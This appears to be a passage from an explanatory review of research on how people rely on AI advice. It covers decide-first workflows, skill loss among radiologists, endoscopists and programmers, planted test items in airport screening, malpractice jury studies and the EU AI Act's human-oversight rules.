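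Real people often try even when nothing obliges them to, unlike the radiologist in the illustration, who cares only about her reward and her effort. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and only their final answer could earn them a $5 bonus.

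People under ordinary conditions spent an average of 14.5 seconds on their first answer and were right 47% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. They did this even though someone who cared only about money and effort could have picked any category and then followed the AI. Their final accuracy was 80.9%, low enough that they would have earned more by always following the AI.

Many other experiments give people little financial reason to think. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on decisions with AI that used online workers. Of the 88 that described how they paid people, 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. Yet forcing reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, where few participants could expect a bonus. So payment alone can't explain how much people think, though someone who is curious about a new task for half an hour may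 be less curious after a year.

Commitment is one possible reason. A person who records an answer may feel responsible for it and so take more care. This could protect her from bad advice, but it could also make her defend a mistake.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested for both effects among trainee teachers in China. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They were given AI advice, which was misleading half the time. One group answered before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first. Both groups had a chance to review their answers. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for the group that answered first. When the advice was good, that group's odds were about 18% lower, though this could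 be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 40% lower to 13% higher). The results fit the idea that committing to an answer both protects people from bad advice and makes them stubborn, but Yan didn't measure commitment and can't separate its effect from other explanations.

Another possible reason is curiosity about why the AI disagrees, though the veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their answers, showed little sign of it. People would feel this curiosity only after giving their first answer, so it can't explain why they would work hard on that answer unless they were already looking forward to comparing it with the AI's.

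People may also want to look competent, to themselves or to others. Almog told half of the participants that, in a short video call, a researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review didn't affect their pay. These participants switched less often, rejecting good advice, and their final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. They didn't seem to think harder, though, since they didn't spend significantly longer on their first answers or get more of them right.

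Almog deliberately chose a task where extra effort makes little difference, so being observed might increase effort more when a radiologist reads a mammogram. But a decide-first workflow automatically records every time she abandons her own answer for the AI's. If her manager treats frequent switching as a sign of weakness, she has a reason to ignore good advice. If her manager instead reviewed the accuracy of her first answers, she would have a reason to think before seeing the advice.

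### Does expecting advice make the first answer worse?

Even people who try on their first answer might try less hard than if no advice were coming. Two earlier experiments provide some evidence against this. Green and Chen's participants made better first estimates than people who had no algorithm, although learning from the algorithm's earlier estimates could have hidden a drop in effort. The physicians in the diagnosis trial knew that help was coming, and their first answers were about as good as those of physicians without AI in an earlier trial. But they worked through only a few cases in an hour while a researcher ran the session.

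Research on pairs of human inspectors suggests why people might keep trying. People tend to slacken when others share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* starts from the expectation that the first of two inspectors won't slacken if the second can see and assess their work. The second inspector is more likely to slacken, especially after a reliable colleague. By this reasoning, a radiologist should read images more carefully before seeing the AI's answer than after. She might not care whether her reading matches the software's, though, unless a person also sees the comparison. The paper also cites evidence that people sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner, which would favour a weakened AI.

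To settle the question, researchers could give all participants the same cases but tell only some participants that the AI's answer will follow. The task would have to reward effort, unlike Almog's, and the cases would have to be unfamiliar enough that participants couldn't learn the answers from earlier advice.

### Has anyone compared these designs with a weaker AI?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either a deliberately weakened AI or a full-strength AI used with one of these designs, and measured both effort and accuracy. Yan varied the order of answers and the quality of the advice, but everyone received the same mix of good and misleading advice, so nobody had a weaker adviser overall. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) included a group that received a random mix of no AI, AI-first and decide-first cases.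 This resembles random withholding, but the experiment was about time pressure and had no weakened AI.

The closest evidence comes from Tejeda and colleagues, who trained three versions of their image classifier to be less accurate than the average person, about as accurate, and more accurate. Each participant worked with only one version and had to learn how good it was from feedback after each image. The table shows people's accuracy with the AI's help.

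| | Weakest AI | Middle AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Decide-first | 56% | 61% | 65% |

Accuracy was 9 to 11 points lower with the weakest AI than with the strongest, while the order of answers changed it by at most three points, which could be due to chance. The weaker AI didn't make people careful enough to make up for its mistakes. But the two rows come from separate experiments, with only 20 to 25 people for each version of the AI. The images were also quick to judge, so people had less effort to cut back on than they would with a resume or a mammogram, and the comparison covers only accuracy, not how hard people worked.

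## Do the benefits last in daily work, and will institutions accept the costs?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and many took less than an hour. A radiologist may use the same software every day for years. In that time she may lose the skill she needs to catch its mistakes, or start clicking through the step meant to make her think. Her hospital may also decide that the extra reading costs too much.

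### How much practice keeps a skill from fading?

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose workers must take over when its AI fails. The workers do the job less well than the AI does when it works. The firm chooses *h*, the share of the work that passes through a worker instead of going to the AI alone. What happens to her skill depends on three other quantities:

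- *π* is the AI's failure rate.
- *φ* is how fast she learns.
- *γ* is how fast she forgets.

When the AI does the work without her, she gets out of practice, and her skill falls in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*). When she takes part, she learns from the cases in which the AI fails, and her skill rises in proportion to *φπh*. The two effects cancel out when

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

If she does less than this share of the work, her skill declines.

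Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to several occupations. For radiology, he assumes that the AI fails 10% of the time, with *φ* at 0.40 and *γ* at 0.45. The required share is then 0.45 / (0.04 + 0.45), or 92%. For software development, he assumes a failure rate of 30%, with *φ* at 0.60 and *γ* at 0.55, which gives 75%. Bauer chose these values to be roughly the right size and did not estimate them from data. Halving *γ*, the rate of forgetting, lowers the figure for radiology to 85%, and raising it by half increases the figure to 94%.

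The next table keeps his other figures for radiology and changes only the failure rate.

| AI's failure rate | Share of cases she must work on |
|---|---|
| 30% | 79% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

In this model, a better AI requires more human work because the person reading the scans learns only from the cases the AI gets wrong. Weakening the AI from 95% to 70% accuracy would cut the required share of human work only from 96% to 79%, and would add 25 wrong answers per 100 scans.

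If the radiologist works on every case before she sees the AI's answer (*h* = 1), her skill can't fall, though it may grow slowly. In each period, it rises by *φπ*(1 − *π*) of the gap between her skill and the AI's, which is 3.6% of the gap if the AI fails 10% of the time and 0.4% if it fails 1% of the time. With the AI that fails 10% of the time, a hospital could excuse her from 8% of scans without harming her skill, but that would save little time.

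The formula probably overstates how much work a decide-first workflow needs. Bauer also considers whether people learn by checking answers that turn out to be correct. If they learn half as much from such a check as from a failure, the share for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. If they learn just as much, the share is 53%, however good the AI is. He thinks people learn little this way, because wrong suggestions badly misled the radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment. But those radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. A radiologist who first reads the scan alone gets practice on every case, then finds out whether her reading matches that of a usually correct AI. Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from this kind of feedback.

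The model is too optimistic in another respect. In the model, workers know when the AI has failed, because they have to do the job themselves. But a radiologist may not find out for years, if ever, that the AI missed a tumour, and until she does, she can't learn from the mistake.

### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The team compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres began using it routinely with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of six percentage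 points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed in print whether AI caused the fall, and that the study's paper now carries a correction.

A trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

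| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found that neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This result is less reliable for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure for finding an adenoma in the Polish study was 0.69.

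The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. A doctor who usually has help may look less carefully without it, even if she has lost no skill. Neither study tested a decide-first workflow, which would be awkward here because the doctor would have to examine the bowel twice.

People who are still learning a skill may have more to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work.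 The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of every participant and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking, for example by asking only about concepts, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included leaving all the coding to the AI, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who had the AI write the code first and then worked to understand it had the highest average, so people may be able to learn from an answer they have already seen if they study it. But only 26 people had the assistant. They also chose how to use it, so the higher scores may partly reflect motivation.

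Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this problem by varying the chatbot itself. Nearly a thousand high school students took part during their maths classes. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a version with safeguards, such as giving hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the safeguarded one by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards largely prevented this loss.

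AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a study session did better on a later test without it, and kept a smaller advantage after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. The overview also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who never asked. As with the programmers' six patterns, these comparisons are weakened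 by the possibility that people who ask for solutions differ from those who don't.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split in much longer records, covering 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work generally improved more slowly, except those who had reached major contests that ban AI. The paper attributes this exception to the skill needed to qualify, which screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. A hospital could likewise have its radiologists occasionally read some scans without AI to find out who is losing skill.

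Recruiters report losing skills too. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 and found signs of lost expertise, especially among junior recruiters, and only marginal gains in efficiency. These findings come from the interviewees' own accounts, given partly in reply to questions about deskilling, so they don't measure how much skill anyone lost.

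The interviews also show a limit of deciding first. The recruiters believed they made the final decisions, but AI was writing the job requirements, drawing up interview scoring guides and summarising what candidates had said. So a recruiter who recorded her own view of a candidate before seeing the AI's could still be judging him by criteria the AI had written.

### Does the first answer become a routine click?

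A single session can't show whether people will still take a forcing step seriously after a year, and there is reason to doubt that they will. Bo and colleagues cautioned that people learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time. The same could happen with a compulsory first answer, which is also requested every time. If nothing depends on that answer, the radiologist has little reason to keep putting effort into it once it becomes routine.

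The risk may be greater with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its finished output, so they need to supervise it while it works. But software that prompted the supervisor for her own judgment before every step would interrupt her constantly, and she might soon click through without reading.

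Because a decide-first workflow records an unaided answer for every scan, a hospital could check whether those answers become faster and less accurate over the months. In breast screening, though, almost every scan is healthy, so the hospital would have to count the cancers each radiologist finds, and there are few of them. If a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and five in 1,000 show cancer, she will see about 25 cancers. A drop from finding 20 of them to finding 15 would mean five more women with missed cancers, but it could easily be due to chance.

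### Planting mistakes for people to find

Airport security has a similar difficulty, because screeners almost never see a real bomb and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of the targets, and looked at fewer objects in each image, when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did.

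Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener whether they caught it. Schwaninger and Wales note that the principle is older than airport screening and quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it for radar monitors in 1964. The planted images make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests may help motivate them. They also show managers which screeners are struggling. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a rule that requires remedial training for screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard.

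The method works only if the planted images look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners at a large European airport 600 planted images from that airport, mixed with threat-free images. About one in six planted images looked artificial. In one, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. But the flaws helped screeners detect few of the threats. At the airport, screeners had missed about 11.7% of planted items, and the team estimated that they would have missed 12.8% if every item had lined up naturally with the objects around it. Items looked artificial in about 45% of images of loose belongings in a tray but only 7% of images of bags, so airports could improve the method by planting more items in bags.

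In the laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets with feedback helped people find other rare targets. This is better evidence than screeners' 88% catch rate for planted bombs, which doesn't prove that planting them helps screeners catch real ones, because real bombs are too rare to provide a good test.

A hospital would have to adapt the method by planting wrong AI answers on old scans, as in the sentinel audits that Yin and colleagues proposed. Otherwise a radiologist could pass the test by copying the AI.

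Planting mistakes has a clear advantage over weakening an AI that is already very good. Suppose the AI is right 99.9% of the time, so a radiologist meets one mistake in 1,000 scans. If the hospital adds 20 old scans with wrong answers, she meets 21 mistakes in 1,020 scans, or about one in 50. She reads 2% more scans, and no current patient gets a worse answer. The hospital would have to give wrong answers on about 20 more of every 1,000 current patients to make mistakes as common by weakening the AI.

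Planted mistakes are a poor substitute for practice, however. In the skill-upkeep formula, raising the failure rate from 1% to 3% lowers the share of cases that a radiologist must work on by only two percentage points, from 99% to 97%.

### What does the extra work cost?

In the trials with veterinary radiologists and physicians, deciding first added little or no measurable time per case. But the people in those trials who saw the AI's answer first still worked on each case, and a hospital may have bought the AI to avoid that work. If a full reading takes four minutes and a quick look at the AI's answer takes one, deciding first takes 300 minutes more per 100 scans than a quick look would. Bauer acknowledges that the practice his formula requires conflicts directly with the faster work that leads organisations to adopt AI.

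The conflict is sharper in software development. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. Engineers who had to write their own version first would lose most of the benefit of using AI. A lighter requirement may be more realistic, such as the energy company Shell's rule that early-career employees must frame a problem before they use AI.

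Employers have reasons to pay for some of this work. In a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw skills declining. But in the model, a firm that values skill only as a backup pays for less practice as its AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need the backup less often. Workers, however, then need more practice to keep their skills. The firm also spends most on its least skilled workers, who gain the most from each hour of practice.

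Competition for staff can change this. If employers pay similar wages, a job that builds skill may attract people who care about their future careers. Firms then have a reason to give more practice to their most skilled workers, for whom extra skill is worth the most. However, those workers can take the skill to another employer. If they care little about how much skill a job builds, the model predicts that firms will provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave.

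Staff may not welcome having to answer before they see the AI's advice, since people in earlier experiments tended to like forcing designs less or find the AI less useful when they did. Many of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt they had to use AI because managers pressured them and they needed to work faster. Managers who brought in AI for speed are also unlikely to welcome a rule that makes the work take longer.

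### How jurors judge a radiologist who read the scan first

Deciding first may reduce malpractice liability enough to offset its costs. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in March 2026. Nearly 300 mock jurors took part, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. They considered the case of a patient with bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

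The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and others that the radiologist had read it twice, first alone and then with the AI. Jurors were almost 50% more likely, in relative terms, to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, rejecting a correct warning. Deciding first seems to make such underreliance more common, so a hospital could face less legal risk from each error while its patients suffered more errors. The experiment didn't cover the opposite case, in which the radiologist finds the bleed unaided and then changes the answer because the AI missed it. A decide-first workflow would keep a record of the correct first answer, and the patient's lawyer could show it to the jury.

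The same team had found earlier that the AI's answer affects how people judge a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their 2025 study, in which just over 56% of people sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. People judged the radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had found. This gives radiologists a legal reason to agree with the AI whenever it flags a scan, even if they think it is wrong.

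Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who worked on both studies, said in an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that people were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. He expects reading images twice to take longer and leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the legal protection. The jurors were responding to invented cases, so a real jury, which would hear from experts and lawyers on both sides, might react differently.

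### Does European law require a first judgment?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes its requirement that the people who oversee a system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

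Article 14 doesn't require overseers to form a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, which is much more demanding than being aware of a bias. The recruitment paper lists questions to help organisations check that they comply. One is about what they have done in the system's design to reduce automation bias, with explanations, deferring to people and "frictional AI" as examples. A forcing step could therefore help an organisation show that it complies, but so could other measures.

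Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't prevent them from seeing the system's answer before they start.

In guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human review of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A radiologist could meet this standard by studying each scan after seeing the AI's answer, but not by just clicking through the answers.

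*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that Article 14 may push designers too far towards scepticism. Article 14 mentions the risk of relying on AI too much but not of relying on it too little, so companies that build these systems may prefer designs that lead people to overrule the AI too often. If the AI is very accurate, that could easily lower their joint accuracy.
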